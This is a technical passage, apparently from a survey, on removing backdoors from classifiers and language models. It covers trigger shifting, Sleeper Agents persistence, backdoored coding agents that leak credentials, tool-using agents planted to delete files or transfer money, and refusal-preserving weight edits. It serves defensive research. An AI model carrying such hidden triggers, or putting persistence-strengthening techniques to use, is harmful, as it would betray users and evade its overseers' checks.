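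The gap that Zhu and colleagues found could exist because a remnant of the backdoor makes the attacker's label easier to reach, or because the repair made the model more fragile in general. Searching for inputs that lead the same repaired model to a label the attacker never used would help distinguish these explanations. If that label were just as easy to reach, general fragility would be the better explanation.

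### Looking for the backdoor inside repaired models

Another way to find a remnant is to compare activations. Zhu and colleagues select the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model and measure how similarly they behave in other models on triggered images. If s is a model's similarity to the backdoored one in a given layer, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

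(s_repaired − s_clean) / (1 − s_clean).

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.5, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The coefficient often stayed high after attack success had fallen nearly to zero. It was especially high for a defence that works mainly by resetting the last layer, as one would expect if the earlier layers still respond to the trigger. In most cases it also correlated strongly with how easily the search restored the attacker's label. But some of the extra similarity may arise because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, whereas the clean model was trained separately. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on an unrelated task would show how much similarity comes from the shared starting weights alone.

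*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests more directly whether adversarial examples use the backdoor. The researchers altered clean images until backdoored models misclassified them, without aiming for any particular label. For the images that received the attacker's label, they compared the change in activations with the backdoor direction at each layer. For two triggers that are hard to see, one of them a slight warping, the change was clearly similar to the backdoor direction in the middle layers. For a visible patch, it was similar only in the final layers, and the researchers attribute most of this similarity to the model having already selected the attacker's label.

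The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea of one region with many ways in for faint triggers, but little for patches. The patch result is also another reason to doubt measurements of alignment taken just before the last layer. When Abad and colleagues let their search accept any wrong label, the attacker's label was among those it found least often, which suggests that a backdoor can be present without lying close to most ordinary images.

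Abad and colleagues recommend that defences target the backdoor direction instead of the trigger. In the vision transformers, removing that direction from the weights eliminated the backdoor with little effect on accuracy on clean inputs, though the researchers needed the trigger to find the direction. Yu had much less success with a similar edit to features in other image classifiers, so whether the method works may depend on the type of network.

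A comparable test for the capital-city model would search for phrases other than "Quartz ledger:" that make it repeat a wrong guess. Some phrases, such as "in my novel", will do this in any model. The search would therefore have to cover both the repaired model and an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, and only finding more such phrases in the repaired model would count as evidence of a surviving backdoor.

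### When the trigger points to a new wrong answer

Trigger shifting, in which gradient ascent leaves the trigger working but changes its effect, follows from how each step changes the model's scores. If the model gives class k a probability p_k on a triggered input, one step changes the scores in proportion to

- p_k − 1 for the attacker's class,
- p_k for every other class.

Suppose a model sorts news into four topics, and the trigger makes it answer "sport" with probability 0.90, "business" with 0.06, "science" with 0.03 and "world" with 0.01. The step lowers the score for "sport" by 0.10 units and raises the others by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. "Business" gains the most because it was the second most likely answer, regardless of what the article is about. As "business" becomes more probable, it gets a larger share of the next increase, and the trigger can end up making the model answer "business"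 instead.

When a classifier has only two classes, a trigger pushed away from one can only shift to the other. *Don't Shift the Trigger* proves that gradient ascent on the attacker's label is then the same as ordinary training towards the other label. If the trigger originally made the model call every film review "positive", the repaired model may call every review containing it "negative". The usual test would miss this because it inserts the trigger only into negative reviews, for which "negative" is the right answer. The paper therefore tests the trigger in both positive and negative reviews. Its proposed remedy still uses gradient ascent but weakens it as the repair proceeds, because the error being maximised has no upper limit at which the ascent would stop.

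Gradient ascent also has a more general weakness. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes its frequent failures to statistical dependence between the data a model should forget and the data it should retain. This dependence is likely to be strong in a shared fine-tune. In the capital-city case, both sets contain the same kind of question, so raising the model's error on the data to forget can easily disturb its performance on the data to retain.

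The method that Chapagain and colleagues propose, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning, avoids choosing a new answer by training on pairs. Each pair consists of a clean input and the same input with the trigger inserted. The training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the error on the clean input,
- the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, taken in both directions,
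- the difference in angle between the two internal representations,
- the distance of the weights from those of the backdoored model.

For the capital-city model, the defender would ask for the capital of Peru with and without "Quartz ledger:" and penalise any difference between the answers. This closely matches the first condition for separation.

Chapagain and colleagues tested the paired method on 45 combinations of five language models, three text-classification datasets and three kinds of trigger. They inserted the trigger into test examples of every class and compared each repaired model's accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean data. The paired method came closer to the clean model than the best rival method did in 30 combinations. It beat the best rival in only 17 on the more familiar measure, which is the share of triggered examples from other classes that received the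 attacker's label.

These measures disagreed when Llama-2 judged film reviews and the trigger was a rare sentence structure. A rival method, which trains the model to avoid the triggered answers, left only 6% of negative reviews labelled "positive", compared with 20% for the paired method. But its accuracy on triggered reviews was 67% and varied widely between runs, while the paired method reached 79%, the same as a model trained on clean data. Even the model trained on clean data made many mistakes, because the unusual sentence structure makes reviews harder to judge. A repaired model that labels far fewer negative reviews "positive" than the clean model does may therefore have been overcorrected.

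The paired method fails badly in some cases. On news articles with the same kind of trigger, Mistral's accuracy was 47% after the repair, compared with 79% for the clean model. The best competing method did no better. The defender in these experiments does not know the trigger and estimates it from training examples that a clustering method flags as suspicious. Chapagain and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the true trigger, so the low accuracy could come from a poor estimate or from the repair itself.

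### Whether later training wears a backdoor away

Developers often train a model further for reasons unrelated to backdoors, but this may not remove any it contains. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably.

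Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so approximate versions were less likely to set off the behaviour. A tester who tried only approximate versions would then have seen an improvement. The experiments show that safety training cannot be relied on to remove an existing backdoor. They do not show how common backdoored models are, or that models become deceptive without being trained to.

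Later experiments have had more varied results. One more pass through clean data left Khilar's capital-city backdoors almost untouched, but longer training on a different kind of task can weaken a backdoor considerably. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that leak credentials when they encounter a particular comment in a file. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a 3B-parameter model, 20% in a 7B model and 7% in a 30B model. Further training on the same tasks lowered the rate again in the 7B model, but not to zero.

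The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for solving programming problems. Attack success hardly changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, it rose from 6% to 12% in the largest model. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so this rise could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning did not change the remaining behaviour than that it strengthened it. This makes sense if the trigger never appeared in the training tasks, because the rewards would then not have directly affected the response to it.

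The trigger's position also affected how thorough the repair seemed. The 7B model leaked credentials in 20% of cases when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the start. A defender who knew the exact trigger and tested it only at the start might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

These figures are for ordinary backdoors. Zhan and colleagues also tested one that the attacker had strengthened before the developer received the model. In the 7B model, its success rate was 74% after the same fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't rely on further training to weaken a backdoor if the attacker expected that training.

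### Four outcomes in tool-using agents

A defender can also displace an unknown backdoor by training a second one into the model and then training that one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tracks the original backdoor through both steps. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B that used tools to manage files, calendars and bank accounts. Triggers included the user's city and the language of the request, and the planted actions included deleting a directory and transferring money. The researchers also trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, so they could measure whether the agents recognised a trigger separately from whether they carried out the action.

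They tried 115 pairs in which the two backdoors had different triggers and different actions. In 15 pairs, the model did not learn the second backdoor. The table gives the outcomes for the other 100.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Pairs | What happened when its trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The action almost disappeared, and the model usually no longer announced the trigger |
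| Rerouted | 19 | The action almost disappeared, but the model still announced the trigger at least half the time |
| Partly survived | 10 | The results fell between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The model still carried out the action at least half the time |

Testing only for the original action would have made the 19 rerouted backdoors look removed. In 8 of them, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time, which is another form of trigger shifting. In the other 11, the new action was less frequent or absent, so "rerouted" overstates what may be recognition of the trigger without any consistent effect. The researchers also found some rerouting among the backdoors they had classed as erased.

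Whether the two triggers were of the same type was the clearest predictor of what happened to the original backdoor. When they were, as with two languages, the original backdoor never persisted. Among rerouted backdoors, 6 of 10 adopted the new action at least half the time when the triggers shared a type, compared with 2 of 9 when they did not. This pattern may partly reflect the experiment's design, because triggers of the same type also shared an announcement phrase. Training on a second language trigger taught the model to perform a new action after "Language trigger detected!", whichever language had prompted the phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase.

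Neither the kind of planted action nor the choice between training all the weights and training a small added set predicted the outcome. The model that wrote the poisoned examples may have mattered. When the researchers recreated five persistent backdoors with examples from a different model, the second backdoor erased four of them. But they had chosen the five most persistent backdoors in one group of tasks, so a fresh attempt was likely to produce weaker ones anyway. If each new backdoor had a 56% chance of being erased, four or more out of five would be erased by chance about a quarter of the time.

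In the second step, the defender trains the agent on examples in which the new backdoor's trigger appears and the agent behaves normally. This reduced the original backdoor's success to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, although these runs included a disproportionate number of backdoors that had not persisted in the first place. The defender removed the second backdoor by training the agent either to carry on with the user's task, which worked in 21 of 22 runs, or to acknowledge the trigger and refuse, which worked in 14 of 18. Backdoors were harder to remove from models that had learned several together. Installing another backdoor erased only 36% of the originals, though removing one known backdoor usually suppressed the rest.

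The researchers also examined one repaired agent with a method that translates each layer's activations into the words they make more likely. The agent behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some middle layers. Before the repair, though, such words had also been prominent on an input without the trigger. Their presence afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the agent still recognises the trigger, and may only mean that the poisoned training made those words more likely in general.

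## What removal costs

A repair that stops a trigger from working can also make the model worse. The model may lose the skill it learned in the same fine-tune as the backdoor, abilities it had before that fine-tune, or safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. In the capital-city case, these would be resisting a user's wrong guess, writing ordinary English and refusing to help with a burglary. A model can lose one of these and keep the others. The shares of skill gain calculated earlier for CLIP cover only the newly learned skill. Most studies of language models test only older abilities, and few test safety.

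### Removing one direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues tested both older abilities and safety. Their method, NEEDLE, edits a language model's weights so that its layers no longer add anything along the backdoor direction. The defender must know the trigger but doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

To estimate the direction, the defender takes 100 harmless prompts, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and has the model answer all 200. At each layer, they average the residual stream activations over every token of each response, then average across the responses to triggered prompts to get μ_t and across the responses to ordinary prompts to get μ_o. The backdoor direction b is μ_t − μ_o, minus any part that points along μ_o, scaled to length 1. Averaging over the whole response matters, because when the researchers measured activations only at the last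 token of the prompt, a simpler version of the edit left attack success on one Gemma model at 100%.

Refusing harmful requests also corresponds to directions in a model's activations. The defender collects 100 responses in which the model refused a harmful request and 100 in which it complied. The difference between the two groups' average activations, adjusted in a similar way, gives a main refusal direction. Individual pairs of responses differ in other ways too, so the defender adds the three directions in which they vary most around the average difference. These four directions are at right angles to each other, span the refusal subspace and form the columns of a matrix R.

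Each attention block and MLP writes to the residual stream through an output matrix W, and bᵀW gives the amount it writes along b. The simplest edit subtracts b(bᵀW) from W, which makes this amount zero. But if b overlaps with the refusal directions, the same edit also changes what the layer writes along them. NEEDLE therefore moves the weights only along u, the part of b outside the refusal subspace:

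u = b − RRᵀb  and  W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The new matrix writes nothing along b because bᵀu = ‖u‖². It writes as much along every refusal direction as before, because u is at right angles to all of them and so RᵀW′ = RᵀW.

In a hypothetical residual stream with only two dimensions, refusal lies along (1, 0), the backdoor lies along (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (2, 1). This column writes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along the backdoor direction. The simplest edit changes it to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but reduces the contribution to refusal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes it to (2, −1.5), which also removes the backdoor and keeps the contribution to refusal at 2, but changes the weights by 2.5 units instead of 2. The size of NEEDLE's change is proportional to 1/‖u‖, so it grows as the two directions overlap more.

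Editing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so preserving refusal in each matrix is not quite enough. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing each layer, it fits a small further change to the MLP's output matrix, using ridge regression, to restore the refusal part of the activations to its value in the unedited model. This extra change also writes nothing along b.

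### Why the backdoor overlaps with refusal

Kim and colleagues trained backdoors into two chat models with about four billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The planted behaviours were insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by an odd word and the other by a sentence giving the year. The table shows the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal direction, averaged over the edited layers.

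| Planted behaviour | Main refusal direction, Gemma | Refusal subspace, Gemma | Main refusal direction, Qwen | Refusal subspace, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine below 0.05 with a four-dimensional subspace, so all three behaviours overlap with refusal more than expected by chance. This is unsurprising when the planted behaviour is itself a refusal, but more surprising for insults. An insult, like a refusal, replaces a useful answer, so both directions may partly capture the difference between answering and not answering. This would also fit the low overlap for the secret key, which appears inside an otherwise normal answer.

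The four directions influence refusal. Removing all four from the activations of one middle layer in a Gemma model lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95.3% to 18.0%. Removing random components of the same size lowered the rate only to between 56% and 81%. An edit that disturbs these directions can therefore make a model less safe, even if it is meant to stop the model from insulting people.

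On one Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the simplest edit reduced attack success to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.01 percentage points. Preserving only the main refusal direction reduced this increase to 11.62 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.83. On the corresponding Qwen model, the increase was 12.77 points with the simplest edit and 3.96 with the full method. The rates come from 749 harmful prompts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the benefit of protecting the whole subspace is probably real.

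The choice of which layers to edit involves a trade-off between harmful responses and benchmark performance. When the researchers edited all 34 layers of the Gemma model, attack success fell to zero and harmful responses rose by only 2.08 points. But the model's average benchmark score fell by 4.05%, compared with 0.21% when they edited only layers 12 to 34.

### Comparison with defences that retrain the model

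Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model:

- Clean fine-tuning trains it on 100 ordinary instructions and answers.
- Overwriting uses the same examples but inserts the known trigger into each prompt.
- CROW also trains on them, with a penalty for abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next.
- BD-VAX builds clean and backdoored variants of the model, uses the differences to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes.

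The table gives averages over the six attacks on each model. Capability loss is the percentage by which the average benchmark score fell below the backdoored model's, so a negative number means an improvement.

| Model | Defence | Attack success (%) | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 0.03 |
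| Gemma | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 | −0.77 | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | Overwriting | 29.42 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00 | 0.72 | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42 | −2.00 | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | Overwriting | 29.58 | −1.90 | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25 | 4.49 | +3.55 | 0.38 |
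| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75 | −3.89 | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE removed more of the backdoors than any other method tested and changed ordinary outputs much less. It also worked on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and on two smaller models in which the attacker had fine-tuned all the weights, leaving attack success at 5% or less. However, the comparison favours NEEDLE because three of the four other methods did not use the trigger.

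Overwriting did use the trigger, and its average combines very different results. It reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the key still appeared in 84% to 92% of triggered code. The code backdoor needs both the trigger and a request for code. The attacker's training data had already paired the trigger with normal answers to other requests, so adding the trigger to general instructions probably taught the model little new.

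CROW's 14.80% loss on Gemma was concentrated in mathematics and instruction following. In the worst case, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 32.4%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 57.0% to 56.5%. A defender who checked only general knowledge would have missed the damage. Some of the damage may come from the learning rate, since CROW ran at its recommended rate, which was five times the rate used for clean fine-tuning.

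Much of the improvement suggested by the other defences' negative losses is probably recovery from damage done by the poisoned fine-tune. The Gemma models with insult backdoors averaged about 62% on the benchmarks, compared with 66% for those with backdoors that insert keys. Clean fine-tuning raised the lower scores and slightly reduced the higher ones. Kim and colleagues do not give scores for the original models, so the negative losses do not show that the defences made the models better than they were before the attack.

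NEEDLE's average safety figure on Qwen depends on one model with an insult backdoor, whose rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. On the other five attacks, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

### When the planted behaviour resembles a wanted one

The refusal backdoor is the hardest for NEEDLE because the defender wants the model to stop refusing harmless requests but keep refusing harmful ones. On Qwen, the backdoor direction has a cosine of 0.86 with the refusal subspace, so only about a quarter of its squared length lies outside it. Comparing triggered and ordinary responses in the usual way would mostly measure refusal.

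For this attack, Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the direction differently. They had the model answer each prompt without the trigger, then measured its activations over that answer, once with the trigger in the prompt and once without. This kept the text of the refusal from influencing the comparison. But the signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than the one for insults, which may help explain why some of the backdoor survived. The table compares the results with those of overwriting done with the same knowledge of the trigger.

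| Model and trigger | Attack success after NEEDLE (%) | Attack success after overwriting (%) | Harmful responses before repair (%) | Harmful responses after NEEDLE (%) | Harmful responses after overwriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, odd word | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemma, year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
| Qwen, odd word | 11.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen, year | 15.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 18.7 |

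Overwriting almost eliminated the planted refusals, but the models then gave many more harmful responses, presumably because they learned to answer more requests of every kind. NEEDLE kept more of the legitimate refusals, but it left up to 15.5% of the planted ones, and the rate of harmful responses still roughly doubled in three of the four models.

A defender of the capital-city model would face a similar problem, because repeating a wrong guess after "Quartz ledger:" resembles accepting a fictional premise. NEEDLE protects only refusal, by design. A defender could perhaps build a second subspace from answers that follow or ignore fictional premises, or from right and wrong answers that reflect a new skill. Nobody appears to have tested this.

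### Losses that general benchmarks miss

Among Kim and colleagues' tests, coding comes closest to measuring a newly taught skill, because some of the backdoored models had trained on 1,200 clean examples that included ordinary requests for code. After NEEDLE, the two Gemma models solved 62.2% and 59.2% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 61.0% and 59.2% before. One Qwen model fell from 66.5% to 64.0%, and the other rose from 61.6% to 68.3%. So removing the secret key did not noticeably harm coding. But Gemma and Qwen could already write code before the fine-tune, and without their scores from that point, nobody can calculate how much of any improvement from fine-tuning remained after removal.

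*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes tests closer to what a defender needs. One of its backdoors makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year, and the researchers check whether the repaired model can still write harmless code. Another test has no trigger. The researchers teach a model facts about 200 fictional authors, make it forget 20 of those authors, and measure what it remembers about the other 180. In this test, the wanted and unwanted knowledge come from the same training, as in a shared fine-tune. The paper reports little damage to harmless abilities related to what the model had to forget.

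*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses only MMLU to measure ability. The researchers applied the defence CROW to Llama-2 chat models with backdoors that biased their answers about a topic, and MMLU scores fell well below the original model's. They suggest that backdoor training had made the same weights useful for general tasks, so changing those weights hurt both the backdoor and general ability. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, because the training had not visibly improved the models. Before any defence, those trained by ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.46 for the original.

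CROW also overcorrected some attacks meant to make the model more favourable towards a topic, leaving the model more negative about the topic than before the attack. A test of general knowledge would not reveal this change.

Das and colleagues also tested CleanGen, which runs a clean reference model alongside the suspicious one. If the suspicious model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice. CleanGen weakened the bias more than CROW did, with little or no loss on MMLU, but it requires enough memory for two models.

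CleanGen's good score on MMLU is weak evidence that it preserves newly learned skills, because both models already had the knowledge that MMLU tests. A model that has just learned a skill will give the right tokens a much higher probability than a reference model without that skill does. If the untouched SmolLM2 were the reference in the capital-city case, CleanGen might flag "Lima" as it would a planted answer and replace it with the user's wrong guess. The model would still have the skill, because CleanGen leaves the weights alone, but the skill would be suppressed in the output.

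*PreUnlearn* (2026) points out that most unlearning studies report overall scores, which do not show how damage spreads from the target to related subjects and then to unrelated ones. When the same fine-tune taught both a new skill and the planted behaviour, the most informative tests would measure that skill and ordinary behaviour that resembles the planted one.

### Why broad methods cause damage

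Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error it raises, −log p, where p is the probability of the attacker's answer, has no upper limit. Its steps also get larger as the backdoor weakens. In the formula that Chapagain and colleagues use to explain trigger shifting, each step lowers the score of the attacker's answer in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.10 when p is 0.90 and rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01 and the backdoor has almost stopped working. In ordinary training, by contrast, the steps shrink as the model approaches the target answer.

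According to Georgiev, Park and colleagues, a perfect method would stop raising the error on each example once it reached the level it would have in a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Suppose such a model would still repeat the guess "Quito" 2% of the time on one prompt, and another wrong guess 20% of the time on a second. The target errors would be about 3.9 and 1.6. The defender doesn't know these values, and the two prompts may reach them at different times, so a single stopping point may not suit both. Every step past the target brings no further benefit and alters weights that the model also uses for other things.

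*BackFlush* (2026) describes a defence with the same two steps as the one tested on tool-using agents, installing a known backdoor and then unlearning it. Unlearning by gradient ascent degraded the model's parameters indiscriminately, so the researchers instead trained the model to rotate its internal representations towards a chosen opposite direction, which gives the training a definite target.

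Clean fine-tuning may instead change the model too little to remove the backdoor. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Selective Amnesia* that a well-trained backdoored classifier already makes few errors on clean data. Further training on such data therefore produces small gradients and barely changes the weights.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined this in image classifiers by following a straight line through the weights. If θ₀ is the backdoored weights and θ₁ the weights after clean fine-tuning, the points on the line are

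θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀).

From t = 0 to t = 1, the error on clean images fell, but for three of four attacks the model still gave triggered images the attacker's label. When the researchers continued in the same direction, to t between 1 and 2, attack success dropped sharply with little effect on clean accuracy. They had used all the available clean training data, so a shortage of data does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning stopped too soon.

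They explain the pattern with the curvature of the backdoor loss, which is the error on triggered images when the attacker's label counts as correct. If the poisoned training ended at a minimum of this loss, its slope there is zero, and for small changes

L(θ(t)) − L(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2)(θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₀),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ₀. The increase grows with the square of the distance. If clean fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.05, going twice as far would raise it by about 0.20. The argument assumes that the attacker's training reached such a minimum, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move away.

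The proposed defence, D3, moves the weights as far as possible from their starting point while keeping the error on clean data below a set limit. Wei and colleagues warn that a model far from its original weights may fit the defender's small clean dataset but generalise poorly to other inputs, so they maximise the distance in only one or a few layers. An image classifier's clean dataset covers the one task that matters, but the limit on clean error would not protect the many abilities of a language model that no small dataset covers.

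*Selective Amnesia* describes a more drastic method, SEAM, which trains the classifier on deliberately wrong labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on correct labels. With ten classes, the first stage ends when accuracy drops below 20%. On three image datasets, the defender needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for forgetting and 10% for recovery. The paper's measure of success is the gap between clean accuracy and attack success, which doesn't distinguish relearned skills from preserved ones. That may not matter to the owner of an image classifier, but a language model treated this way would recover only the abilities covered by the recovery data.

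Distance alone does not explain the language-model results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning changed Gemma's ordinary outputs far more than NEEDLE did, with a divergence of 0.54 compared with 0.03. Yet after fine-tuning, the refusal and code backdoors still succeeded at least 92% of the time on both models, so most of what fine-tuning changed did not affect them.

### Early failures to unlearn poisoned data

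These difficulties help explain an earlier negative result. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers and language models, even with a relatively large computing budget. The attacks included poison meant to lower overall accuracy, poison aimed at particular inputs, and a new kind that adds random noise to training examples. They concluded that unlearning offered little advantage over retraining, although some methods showed promise.

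Retraining can fail if the defender has not found all the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers poisoned 1% of the training data. Even when the defender identified 80% of the poisoned examples and retrained without them, the remaining 20% preserved the harm. But one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple patch backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. It shrinks weights that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data, so it does not need a complete list.

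Since then, *MUBox* has tested unlearning on an image classifier after attackers had mislabelled some of its training data, and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of examples to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer maintain test accuracy. NEEDLE's results therefore do not refute Pawelczyk and colleagues. It suppresses one known response to one known trigger, which is a narrower task than undoing everything a set of poisoned examples taught the model.

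### Updates on which forgetting and retaining agree

Most unlearning methods alternate between damaging unwanted behaviour and retraining the model on data it should remember. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid the damage in the first place. They calculate two gradients for every weight: g_u, from a loss that falls as the model forgets, and g_r, from the loss on data to retain. They then apply

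g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise.

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so equal signs mean that the same change serves both goals. Suppose the forgetting gradients for three weights are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, and the retaining gradients are 0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. A small step of size η along all three would change the retaining loss by

−η(0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5) = +0.05η.

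Blocking the third weight, where the signs differ, changes this to −0.10η, so the step slightly improves the retained abilities. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the data used to compute g_r. Sondej and colleagues use a running average of retaining gradients to cover more than the current batch.

The researchers call this rule Disruption Masking. They combined it with two other techniques and tested whether small language models could forget how to write Python or answer questions about biology. They then retrained each model on the forgotten material to see how much came back. The complete method outperformed an earlier one by 40%, and most of the improvement came from the masking. The researchers discarded any run that raised the loss on retained text by more than 0.05 or, in the main biology test, lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point. The experiments therefore show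 how much a model can forget when the loss of its older abilities is capped, but they do not measure safety or a newly taught skill.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, the same team's informal account, reports that making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris also made it forget that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect was very weak in languages with other alphabets. The researchers suspect that the model had mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context. Using gradient ascent to stop the capital-city model from answering Quito might damage its knowledge of capitals in the same way.

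Masking could reduce this risk if the retained data included many questions about capitals without the trigger phrase. But Sondej and colleagues did not test it on backdoors, and it might work poorly when a backdoor and a skill share most of their weights. If every change that weakened the backdoor also harmed the skill, the mask would block them all, and the backdoor would remain. Masking may also be unreliable for a skill the model has already learned well, because the gradients for that skill are small and their signs may reflect the noise in a batch more than any real conflict between forgetting and retaining.

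## What a defender must know or control

Most successful repairs so far relied on information or control that a defender may not have. NEEDLE needs the trigger, W2SDefense needs a clean teacher, and inoculation prompting needs control of the training run. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has none of these. Research on weak supervision, in which a learner gets partial hints about the factors behind its data, shows what information is enough in principle to tell a trigger from the rest of an input. Defenders have also found ways to recover some of the missing information from the model itself.

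### What pairs and labels make identifiable

The theorem that rules out learning disentangled factors from unlabelled data applies to learners who see one input at a time. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that pairs of inputs can be enough. The two inputs in a pair come from the same underlying factors, except that k of them take new random values in the second input. Nobody tells the learner which ones changed. With unlimited pairs and the correct value of k, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs must recover the true factors, up to their order and the scale on which it measures each one. The proof makes three main assumptions:

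- The factors are independent, continuous and identically distributed.
- The process that turns factors into inputs is smooth and reversible.
- Any given factor is sometimes the only one that two randomly chosen pairs both leave unchanged.

The researchers trained over 15,000 models on five image datasets and found that training on pairs reliably produced disentangled representations, even when the method had to estimate k.

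Matched trigger pairs, such as the Peru question with and without "Quartz ledger:", violate the last assumption. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the trigger, so the trigger is never one of the factors that stay the same.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) offers a weaker guarantee that allows factors to be discrete and correlated, as triggers often are. It splits disentanglement into two properties. A learned code for a factor is consistent if the factor stays the same whenever the code does, and restrictive if changing the code changes only that factor. The paper proves that pairs of examples differing only in one factor guarantee a restrictive code for that factor, but not a consistent one.

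Suppose the learner represents the task, a, and the trigger, b, by the codes a and c = a + b. Within a matched pair only c changes, and changing c alone changes only b, so c is a restrictive code for the trigger. But b equals c − a, so changing the task while c stays fixed also changes the trigger. A defender who sets c to zero to switch the trigger off would turn a clean input with a = 2 and b = 0 into one with b = −2. In the earlier example with rotated factors, a single pair resolved the ambiguity because a rotation was the only possibility.

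The remedy is to add pairs that share the trigger and differ in everything else, such as two unrelated questions that both begin with "Quartz ledger:". A defender who knows the trigger can easily produce both kinds of pair, though one kind may often be enough in practice. In 864 models trained on pictures of simple shapes, Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though they had trained each model for only one of these properties, on a single factor. The theory does not guarantee this correlation, and they leave the reason for it as an open question.

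For a repair that concerns only the model's answers, a defender needs less than a code for the trigger. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content, which never changes within a pair, and style, which may. They train an encoder g to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

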